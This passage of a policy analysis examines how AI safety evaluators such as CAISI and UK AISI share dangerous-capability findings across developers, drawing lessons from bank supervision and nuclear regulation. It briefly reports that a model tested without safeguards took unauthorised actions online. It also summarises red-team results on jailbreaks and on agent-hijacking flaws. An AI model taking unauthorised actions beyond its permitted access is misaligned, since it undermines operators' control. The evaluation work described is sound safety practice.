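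In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS finished the rule. Some state and EU laws now require reports, but the main official route at the federal level is testing by CAISI under voluntary agreements with developers.

### What CAISI sees

The first agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

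In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still unreleased models. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so it could often measure the underlying models' capabilities.

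Neither announcement mentions access to training data or training methods. CAISI may therefore find that A's model has a dangerous capability without learning what produced it. It would then have to test other models to find out whether they share it.

Staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, so those agencies can learn of a finding early. These staff also give regular feedback through TRAINS, a task force of national-security experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements support testing in classified environments, where A may not see the details of its own result.

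### Who controls the results

NIST has not announced who owns the results of CAISI's tests, or whether CAISI may give them to another developer. Ownership may matter less than secrecy, since the US government can't hold copyright in its own work. The developer whose model was tested mainly needs to know whether CAISI must keep the results secret.

If the agreements are cooperative research and development agreements, a standard contract between federal laboratories and companies, federal law lets the laboratory protect some results from disclosure for up to five years. The results must be ones that would have counted as trade secrets or confidential business information had the company supplied them. This could include a score that CAISI produces itself, which the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act may not cover. The protection is optional, though, so A would want CAISI to promise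 it in writing.

CAISI can more easily tell a developer about its own model. In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' systems, and NIST reported that both companies had published the improvements they made. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Other developers of similar agents could read about the flaws only because OpenAI chose to publish them.

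CAISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, but it belongs to the same department as BIS, which administers export controls. A developer that volunteers a model for testing has to consider whether a bad result might reach officials who can restrict the model. NIST also lists understanding international AI competition among the purposes of the agreements, so the government has uses for the results beyond safety.

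A developer may rely partly on trust in the people who run the institute, whose leadership can change quickly. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that Chris Fall became CAISI's director after Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days.

### Britain's institute and the joint tests

UK AISI has had unusually deep access to models for an institute set up without legal power to demand them. In June 2024, Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release. UK AISI then shared its results with the American institute under a memorandum of understanding, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by MeriTalk. This is a clear case of a government tester passing results about a named company's model to another government, apparently with the company's approval.

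Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For the report on o1, the American institute tested the model on 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, while the best of the older models used for comparison, which included Anthropic's, solved 35%. OpenAI didn't have to give Anthropic anything for the institute to make this comparison.

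UK AISI's access had become much riskier by 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online. UK AISI published its own report of the incident on 4 August, so it can at least sometimes publish embarrassing information about a developer that gave it access. It presumably can't do this too freely, because the next developer could refuse it access.

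UK AISI would find it harder to justify passing A's method to B than sharing a result within government. If A had supplied the method in confidence, A could sue for breach of confidence. Britain's Freedom of Information Act also exempts such material from public requests. UK AISI could still tell B that B's own model had failed a test.

### The international network

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members include Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which better describes its members' joint work.

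The network's first joint exercise shows that it is still far from being a system for sharing secret findings. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and the accuracy of its answers about supplied text. Anyone could download the model, and the abilities tested are not considered dangerous. The institutes wanted to learn whether they could run the same test and get comparable results, which they would need to do before relying on each other's findings.

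The network has no power to demand a model or to make a member disclose a result. Members would have to share confidential findings under a separate arrangement, such as the one between Britain and the United States. Unlike most of the institutes, the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers. It might be able to use a confidential finding from another member against the developer, so that member would have to decide whether to take that risk with a company whose cooperation it needs.

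### How one tester can compare several developers

Suppose an institute tests developer A's model in March and finds that the model can break into a defended network when given note-keeping software. In April, the institute tests developer B's model on the same network with the same software. It can do this without telling B that A's model succeeded or telling A that it is testing B's model.

Because the institute runs the test itself, it doesn't have to rely on company A's account or reconcile the two companies' thresholds. Its runs on company A's model also show how well the test works.

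B might still learn something from the institute's prompts, which appear in B's own logs. The institute can avoid this if B gives it a copy of the model, but a company with a closed model has good reason to refuse.

An institute can test open-weight models without asking the developer. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

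The safeguards result shows that a finding about one developer's models may not apply to another's. A regulator that knew only about DeepSeek's weakness and assumed its competitors shared it would have been badly wrong. But all seven models were already public, so the exercise didn't test whether CAISI could keep one company's secrets from another. The Commerce Department also used the results to promote American AI, which is a reason to read the choice of comparisons carefully.

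UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, instead gave trends for the whole industry, based on tests of more than 30 models. On cyber tasks suitable for an apprentice, the models' average success rate had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological misuse requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. UK AISI didn't identify the models, which protects the developers from bad publicity but leaves customers unable to tell which model to avoid.

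UK AISI did name the models when it compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two. On a separate set of expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 scored about 71% and Mythos Preview about 69%, a difference within the margin of error. UK AISI showed that the two companies had reached much the same level, without either having to see the other's unpublished tests.

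### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The closest thing to a real test of sharing a finding with others began with Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The launch partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic said at the time that it had already been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

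| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to Glasswing partners |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary federal review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models |
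| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group, at the government's request |
| About 30 June | The export controls end after 18 days |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

Mythos influenced policy towards other companies. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, and that a new class of models able to hunt for security flaws had accelerated the change. Officials had seen what one company's model could do and decided to examine the next ones, whoever made them. This is the mildest way to apply a finding about one company's model to other companies, because it leads only to a test.

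The delay to GPT-5.6 is harder to interpret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's launch statement, in which the company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, OpenAI started with a limited preview and told officials who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

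So the government had information about GPT-5.6 from its developer and did not need to infer anything from Mythos. OpenAI's quoted statements do not mention Mythos either. Officials may have worried about GPT-5.6 sooner because of what they had learned about Mythos, but only a statement from one of them or an internal document would establish that.

The Center for American Progress thinks that Anthropic's treatment influenced OpenAI in another way. The export controls had been in force for two weeks when OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, and the think tank is certain that the company had taken note. This is an inference, but the timing makes it reasonable. If it is right, Anthropic's case mattered because OpenAI saw in it what the government might do to a developer that refused. It would not mean that anyone had learned anything about GPT-5.6 from evidence about Mythos.

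OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview in British tests before June, yet the Commerce Department restricted only Anthropic's models. If officials were worried only about the flaw in Fable's safeguards, and had no evidence of the same flaw in GPT-5.5, they were right not to assume GPT-5.5 had it too without a test.

A less flattering explanation is that the action against Mythos grew out of the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February, in which the administration was trying to designate it a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, argues that this history, together with the secrecy, leaves little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt. But it concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have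 done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

If the Commerce Department had told a judge in confidence what it had found in Fable, and whether it had looked for the same thing in GPT-5.5, the judge could have checked whether the department was treating similar cases the same way. Neither company would have had to see the other's results.

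### Who got early access

Besides warning its members, Glasswing gave them an advantage over competitors outside the programme. A member bank or software company could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own systems months before attackers had a comparable tool. Members could also learn to work with a stronger model before everyone else. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were members and build frontier models themselves, so Anthropic was letting some of its rivals study a capability first-hand, even if they did not see how it had trained the model.

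The objection that this was unfair has some merit, but if Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, criminals would have received it on the same day as defenders. Fixing a flaw in a widely used program also protects people outside Glasswing. That argument works well for an operating system or a web browser, but less well for software that only one bank uses.

Anthropic answered part of the objection by letting in more organisations. On 2 June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had added 150 to a group that already included big technology companies and banks. But a larger group is harder to supervise, and Anthropic still chose its members.

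The government knew who the partners were in the GPT-5.6 preview, which raises a different worry, that an administration could favor its political allies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that counts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that without public rules, nobody outside would know if it did.

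PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic told the European Commission it needed US permission to share Mythos. CNBC's sources said the US government generally opposed giving the model to other governments because it wanted to keep the American lead in AI. The Commission met with Anthropic four or five times. OpenAI, by contrast, had already given the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May.

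UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in the spring and Mythos 5 in the summer, although it had no legal right to either model. The European Commission struggled to get access, even though the EU has a detailed AI law. The AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so this isn't a fair test of what legal power can achieve. But it does suggest that a long working relationship with a developer, and with Washington, can matter more than a statute when a finding is new.

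### The accord of 29 September

Six companies signed an accord with Trump at the end of September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
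2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

None of this amounts to a duty to share findings. The first layer should produce dangerous-capability findings, but the reports go to the company's own board. Mascellino mentions no obligation to inform CAISI, another agency or a competitor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and somebody could raise a finding at such a meeting, but they could also discuss standards without sharing any test results.

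*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." The accord gives them little means of doing so. Anthropic can't police OpenAI's testing if it never sees the results, and each company's auditor looks at that company alone. If several companies hired the same auditor, it could compare their models much as UK AISI does, but it would presumably owe each of them confidentiality, so it would need permission to warn one client about something it had found at another.

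The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. It could still lead to more findings, because a company that sets up independent checks of its monitoring is less likely to miss or conceal a dangerous capability. A board committee that learned of a serious finding might also press the company to tell the government.

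Trump said the same day that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who might sit on it. The board's members would need access to test results from both companies to act on a finding at one before the other released a similar model, and the accord doesn't give them that access.

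## How bank supervisors keep examination findings secret and still use them across banks

Bank supervisors have long used confidential findings about one bank to supervise its competitors. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise state-chartered banks alongside state regulators, and the Federal Reserve also oversees the holding companies that own banks. Examiners read internal documents, question staff and rate each bank, but the public sees very little of the results.

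### Who owns an examination report

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is material from bank examinations that belongs to the regulator and that the bank may not freely disclose. The Federal Reserve's definition, in eCFR's *§ 261.2 Definitions*, includes examination reports, supervisory assessments and anything derived from them, as well as a bank's rating and its correspondence with examiners about their findings. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 261.20*, this material remains the property of the Federal Reserve Board whoever holds it. Unless an exception applies, nobody may disclose it without written permission from the Board's general counsel. A bank therefore can't publish its own rating, whether good or bad.

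The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) justifies the secrecy mainly on the grounds that banks will tell examiners more if they expect the information to stay private. Publishing a bad rating could also start a run on the bank.

Freedom-of-information law exempts examination records, but someone suing a bank can still ask a court for them. Federal judges developed the bank examination privilege to shield examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations unless the other side shows good cause. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended* explains that only the regulator can assert the privilege, and that federal courts generally apply state privilege law when a lawsuit rests on state law, because Congress never put the federal privilege in a statute. In *SBAV v. Porter Bancorp* (2015), a federal court in Kentucky found that state law did not protect the FDIC's and Federal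 Reserve's examination records. The agencies asked the court to reconsider, but the case settled before it ruled on the request.

Another rule, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), lets a bank show a lawyer's confidential advice to a supervisor and still withhold it from everyone else. Normally, showing such advice to an outsider waives the privilege, and an opponent in court can then demand it. Bank regulators had already taken the position that sharing with a supervisor was no waiver, and Congress wrote it into law in 2006, according to the CFPB's *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information*. The statute doesn't make an ordinary document privileged.

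AI developers have no equivalent statute of their own. If developer A gave CAISI a lawyer's memo on whether a finding triggered a reporting duty, A might lose privilege over the memo. New York could be an exception. The bank statute, as given in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, covers a submission by "any person" to a state bank supervisor in any supervisory or regulatory process, and New York's new AI office sits inside the state's bank supervisor. A developer could argue that its reports to that office qualify, though Congress was clearly thinking of banks.

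### How a weakness at one bank reaches the others

A supervisor that finds a weakness at bank A can run a horizontal examination, which checks many banks for the same issue. Bank B gets the same questions as the others, and the supervisor doesn't have to tell B that A had a problem. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that applies bank supervision to AI, says that supervisors turned more to these reviews after the 2008 crisis, when critics blamed them for examining each bank in isolation. Supervisors can also add a topic to every ordinary examination. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine review.

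Each bank gets a private letter about its own weaknesses. If a problem is common, the supervising agency can also publish guidance on what it expects of all banks, without naming the ones it learned from. Tarullo (2026) notes that the agencies accept that such guidance is not legally binding. An examiner who wants to act against another bank still has to find something wrong at that bank.

The foreclosure scandal of 2010 shows how one company's problem can lead to general guidance. GMAC Mortgage, part of Ally Financial, suspended evictions in 23 states that September, after an employee testified that he signed thousands of foreclosure documents a month without checking the facts in them. In the last quarter of the year, federal regulators examined 14 mortgage servicers, which handled about two-thirds of the market. Examiners read roughly 2,800 foreclosure files and found critical weaknesses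 in how the companies prepared documents, oversaw the process and supervised outside lawyers.

The regulators published a joint report in April 2011 that listed the 14 companies but described their weaknesses collectively. They issued enforcement orders against the companies at the same time. In June, the OCC published guidance on foreclosures for national banks, including those outside the review.

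That took about nine months. The regulators had the power to read the other servicers' files, so they checked whether those servicers shared GMAC's problem rather than assuming it. The case is a poor test of secrecy because the first evidence came from court testimony. Cases that begin with a confidential finding are harder to document because outsiders cannot trace the lesson back to a bank when the guidance conceals its source.

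The Federal Reserve's 2013 report on how large banks plan their capital, the funds that absorb losses, is a better test of anonymity. The Federal Reserve had reviewed these plans every year, and its main review in 2013 covered only 18 companies. The report compared stronger and weaker practices at "some" banks without identifying them. A bank could recognise its own weak practice and see a better one, but it couldn't easily tell which competitor had supplied the example.

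### Leaks

The best-known leak of CSI involved Rohit Bansal, a former examiner who left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and joined Goldman Sachs in 2014. He obtained confidential documents from Jason Gross, who still worked at the New York Fed, and shared some with colleagues at Goldman. Goldman was advising a bank that Bansal had once supervised.

Goldman dismissed Bansal and his superior. In October 2015, it agreed to pay New York's Department of Financial Services $50 million and to accept no new consulting work for three years if the work required access to the department's confidential information. The Federal Reserve fined Goldman another $36.3 million in August 2016, alleging that Goldman staff had also used confidential supervisory information in presentations to win business. Bansal and Gross each pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of government property and received probation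 and a fine.

That charge applied because the documents belonged to the government. If an agreement with CAISI let developer A keep ownership of a test report, prosecutors would have to rely on other laws, such as trade secret law. A similar leak is plausible in AI because people who can test frontier models often come from the developers and may return to them.

Secrets can also leak without an insider's help. In 2025, the OCC told Congress that intruders had broken into its email system and accessed highly sensitive information about banks. SIFMA, a securities industry association, complains in *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) that once data leaves a bank's systems, the bank can see little of how the recipient copies, protects or deletes it.

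On 16 July 2026, the three agencies announced a common way to handle the most sensitive material. Examiners can review it on-site instead of transferring it to agency computers, according to the FDIC (2026). The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a material data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them. Bank managers identify the documents they consider highly sensitive. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives detailed penetration test results as an example.

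A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. Its detailed results are much like an elicitation method because they explain how the testers succeeded. An AI regulator could read A's method at A's offices and take away only its conclusions, which would protect A's method from a breach at the regulator. But to run the same test on B's model, an examiner would have to take away enough of the method to repeat it.

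### What secrecy hid at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew about $42 billion. The Federal Reserve then published a review by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with examination records that are normally secret. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. In 2021 examiners had criticised its preparations for a cash shortage, and in 2022 they had lowered its management rating. Its investors and depositors had not seen any of these findings.

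Critics of the secrecy argued that investors and large depositors could have pressed the bank to fix its problems if they had known about them. The usual reply is that the same news could have caused the run sooner. Disclosure might also have achieved less than critics hoped, because much of the danger was already public. The bank's 2022 accounts showed unrealised losses of about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity, on bonds it planned to keep, and most depositors did not react until March.

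Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. Secrecy kept outsiders from seeing how slow the supervisors were, but it was probably not the main cause of the bank's failure. Secrecy could likewise hide an AI regulator's failure to test B after learning of a finding at A.

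### The rule changes of 2026

Banks have complained that the rules on CSI are too strict. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) had already let them share CSI with consultants and contractors without prior approval. In 2026, the FDIC and then the OCC proposed to go further. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes the details:

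- Banks could share CSI with affiliates, service providers, candidates for senior jobs and potential merger partners without asking each time, subject to various conditions.
- Under the OCC's version, a trade association could collect CSI from banks for up to three months to publish anonymised totals or argue on its members' behalf.
- Both agencies would allow the disclosure of CSI after 25 years.
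- The OCC would drop its rule's references to criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure. Other criminal statutes, including the one that Bansal and Gross broke, would still apply.

Neither proposal has a general exception for warning a competitor. If examiners find a weakness at A, A may tell a prospective buyer about it but not a rival that may have the same weakness. Warning rivals remains the supervisor's job. The OCC would, however, let a bank disclose documents it had created for its own purposes, so the same business plan could be CSI in the OCC's files but not in the bank's. An AI law could make the same distinction, so that A could still warn B about a result from A's own tests after reporting it to the regulator.

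The OCC and FDIC also narrowed what examiners look for. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that a 27 August rule directs examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. This may spare banks trivial criticism, but a similar limit would work badly for AI, because a dangerous-capability finding can be serious long before it costs the developer any money.

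### Whether the model would work for AI developers

Several writers have proposed bank-style supervision for AI. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would require companies to accept supervision before training models above a computing threshold. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they would mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

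The power to revoke a licence matters for sharing because a company that needs the licence can't easily leave supervision. A bank needs a charter to operate even if it dislikes how the OCC uses its secrets, whereas a developer that dislikes how CAISI uses its results can stop providing models. CAISI therefore has to be careful about using developer A's finding against developer B, and even more careful about using it against A. In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet models, like the one that regulates American brokers (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Its ability to use one member's finding against that member or another would depend partly on whether developers could refuse its tests.

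Permanent examiners would be easier to arrange. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) suggests that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that a physical presence matters less than a team that knows one company well. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. According to the essay, only three to six US companies are at the AI frontier, so teams of that size would need at most 120 people. Finding that many people with the right skills could be hard.

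The essay also predicts that supervisors will have little interest in training algorithms, which are highly sensitive commercially. That may be right when they are judging A alone, but not when they are deciding whether A's finding probably applies to B.

Examiners who spend years with one company may come to share its outlook. The essay quotes remedies from a longer paper by Wills, including more horizontal examinations, moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, and making them wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised. In AI, an examiner who moved from A to B would also bring her knowledge of A's methods to B. The waiting period could probably be shorter than in banking, because a method may lose most of its commercial value within a year.

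Anonymity is the hardest part of bank supervision to copy for AI. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, so "one bank we examined" reveals almost nothing about which bank it was. If there are five frontier AI developers and developer B receives an anonymous finding about a rival, B can rule itself out and has four candidates left. If only developers A and C have models strong enough to show the capability, B has two candidates, and it may be able to identify the right one from news of a delayed release.

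Bank supervisors face a milder version of this problem with the largest banks, and the 2013 capital report suggests a partial answer. An AI regulator could write that some developers give a model several days and its own tools in a hacking test while others stop after an hour, and that the regulator expects the longer test. Developer B would learn that its testing was weak without learning what developer A's model had done. This works for lessons about how to test, but not for the news that a model can now help a beginner make a particular weapon, because that is a fact about one model and the regulator may be unable to present it as part of a range of practices.

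Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines the whole process at a fictional developer, Unicorn AI. Government evaluators get further than the company's testers on hacking tasks and find that its model has crossed a threshold. The lead examiner sends a confidential letter, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan that includes better elicitation. Some months later, the regulator uses the dispute, along with evidence from other developers, to set a minimum elicitation method for every developer's cyber tests. The other companies then have 60 days to revise their safety frameworks.

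The scenario is an advocacy group's illustration, so it provides no evidence that the process would work, but it shows where the banking model is hardest to apply. A guideline can require banks to keep better records without helping anyone commit a crime, but a standard that sets a minimum elicitation method has to reveal some of that method. The process is also slow. A competitor could release a similar model in the months before the new standard took effect, and the regulator would have to test that model using what it had learned at Unicorn.

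## How nuclear regulators and operators spread the lessons of one plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) names the plant and publishes what went wrong, whereas bank supervisors usually conceal which bank a lesson came from. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities run, also sends its members confidential reports about one another's mistakes. After an accident at one plant that another plant's experience could have helped prevent, the industry created INPO and the NRC began paying much more attention to events at individual plants.

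### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the supply of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and kept releasing coolant. The operators thought the system had plenty of water because of a misleading gauge, so they cut back the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes and blocked the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and was not seriously damaged.

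Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, recalls the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He writes that it began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At Three Mile Island, the reactor was near full power, the operators took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers warned colleagues that operators needed more precise instructions for this situation, but the warning got lost inside the company. NRC staff also knew about the Davis-Besse event, but they didn't get its lesson to the operators in Pennsylvania. The people who understood the danger had no reliable way to reach those operators, and trade secrets and fear of attackers had little to do with that.

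### What the NRC sends to other plants

A generic communication is a notice the NRC sends to many plants about a problem found at one or a few. The NRC's *Generic Communication Products* describes four kinds.

| Kind | When the NRC uses it | What the plant's operator has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulletin | For significant and urgent problems, without waiting for public comment | Answer in writing |
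| Generic letter | For technical problems that can wait for public comment | Usually answer, though the NRC seldom invokes its legal power to compel one |
| Regulatory issue summary | To explain a policy or invite volunteers for a pilot scheme | Nothing |
| Information notice | To describe recent events at other plants | Consider whether the problem could arise at its own plant; no reply |

A bulletin gets its force from 10 CFR 50.54(f), a regulation that lets the NRC require written answers, under oath, so it can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report from GAO, Congress's audit agency, points out that a bulletin doesn't compel a repair. To impose a new safety measure, the NRC normally needs an order or a new rule, and often an analysis showing that the benefit justifies the cost, so it can ask a question much sooner than it can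 require a change.

The NRC posts these notices on its website, so anyone can read them.

### What INPO adds

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It collects event reports from its members, sorts them by seriousness and circulates the lessons. After the worst events it writes recommendations for every plant, and its inspectors later check whether each plant has followed them. According to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO has a staff of 300, plus about 60 people on loan from the industry.

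INPO also grades each plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives still face questions from their peers about a bad result, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the reasons the system works. Pressure from INPO can even lead a utility to shut a plant down or replace its executives, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The slides also report that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

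Utilities tolerate being graded and inspected by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because each of them could suffer for another's accident. The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from that idea. Federal law also makes them share the financial liability, because after a serious enough accident the owner of every reactor has to contribute to the compensation. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the nearest equivalent in AI, passes information between its members but doesn't grade them or send anyone to check what they did with it.

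When a private channel already carries a warning, the regulator can end up not issuing a public one. In 1991, the General Accounting Office found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had skipped its own information notice about 12 times in two years because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had already alerted the industry. This left the public without warnings that the plants had received. A regulator that relied on the Frontier Model Forum in the same way would do more damage, because several AI developers don't belong to it and wouldn't get the warnings.

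### The cracks at Oconee

In February 2001, Duke Energy inspected the top of the Oconee 3 reactor in South Carolina. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and most of them hold the machinery that moves the control rods. Nine of the nozzles had white deposits around them, each smaller than a cubic inch. The deposits were boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water. Closer tests found 47 signs of cracking in those nine nozzles.

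Engineers had known about lengthwise cracks in such nozzles for a decade and didn't consider them urgent. But two of the nozzles at Oconee 3 had cracks running almost halfway around them. Such a crack could eventually break off a nozzle and let the coolant out. Duke's ultrasonic tests had picked up both cracks, but the company at first dismissed them as harmless surface flaws.

The NRC first sent operators of the country's other pressurised-water reactors its mildest form of notice, *Information Notice 2001-05* (2001), on 30 April. After a similar crack turned up at Oconee 2 and an exchange with the industry left the agency unsatisfied, it sent the same operators a bulletin on 3 August.

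NRC's *Bulletin 2001-01* (2001) left very little out. It named the plant and the owner, gave the alloy and the welding method, and even gave the temperature to which the builders had cooled the nozzles before fitting them. From this, an engineer elsewhere could work out most of what a regulator needs in order to extend a finding:

- The result was sound, because Duke had examined the metal itself.
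- The cause was probably shared, because every pressurised-water reactor in the country had nozzles of similar design and manufacture.
- The usual method of detection might fail. Insulation or old deposits could hide a leak, and a badly cracked nozzle might leak hardly at all.
- All the plants faced much the same standard, since NRC regulations did not permit cracks through the nozzle wall.

Some plants were more likely to have the problem than others. The industry had ranked them by how many more years at full power each would need to match Oconee 3's exposure to heat, and the NRC used that ranking to decide how thorough each plant's inspection should be. Plants within five years of Oconee 3 needed either a visual inspection that they could prove would reveal a leak or a test of the metal's interior. Those between five and 30 years away needed only a careful visual inspection, and the rest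 needed nothing new.

The NRC wrote in the bulletin that the ranking model had large uncertainties and "no predictive capability". Inspectors had just found cracks at an Arkansas reactor that an earlier version had placed more than 15 years behind the most vulnerable plant. But the agency was only using the model to choose which plants to inspect, and it worked well enough for that. By the end of November, inspectors had found cracked nozzles at every Babcock & Wilcox reactor in the country except Davis-Besse, where they had not yet looked.

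### The delay at Davis-Besse

The bulletin gave operators 30 days to describe their nozzles, their insulation, and every relevant inspection of the past four years. High-risk plants that didn't plan to inspect by 31 December 2001 had to explain why they could safely keep running.

FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut the reactor for refuelling at the end of March. The NRC doubted its reasons and drafted an order to close the plant by the December deadline. By GAO's count, the NRC had only once ordered an operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after it found control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The two sides compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

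Why the NRC gave way is disputed. Its inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the cost to FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The agency's chairman, writing for all five commissioners, called that report largely "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" (NRC (2003)). GAO's later criticism is harder to dismiss. It found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant, and that the agency's risk estimate, though too low, still exceeded the level it generally accepts.

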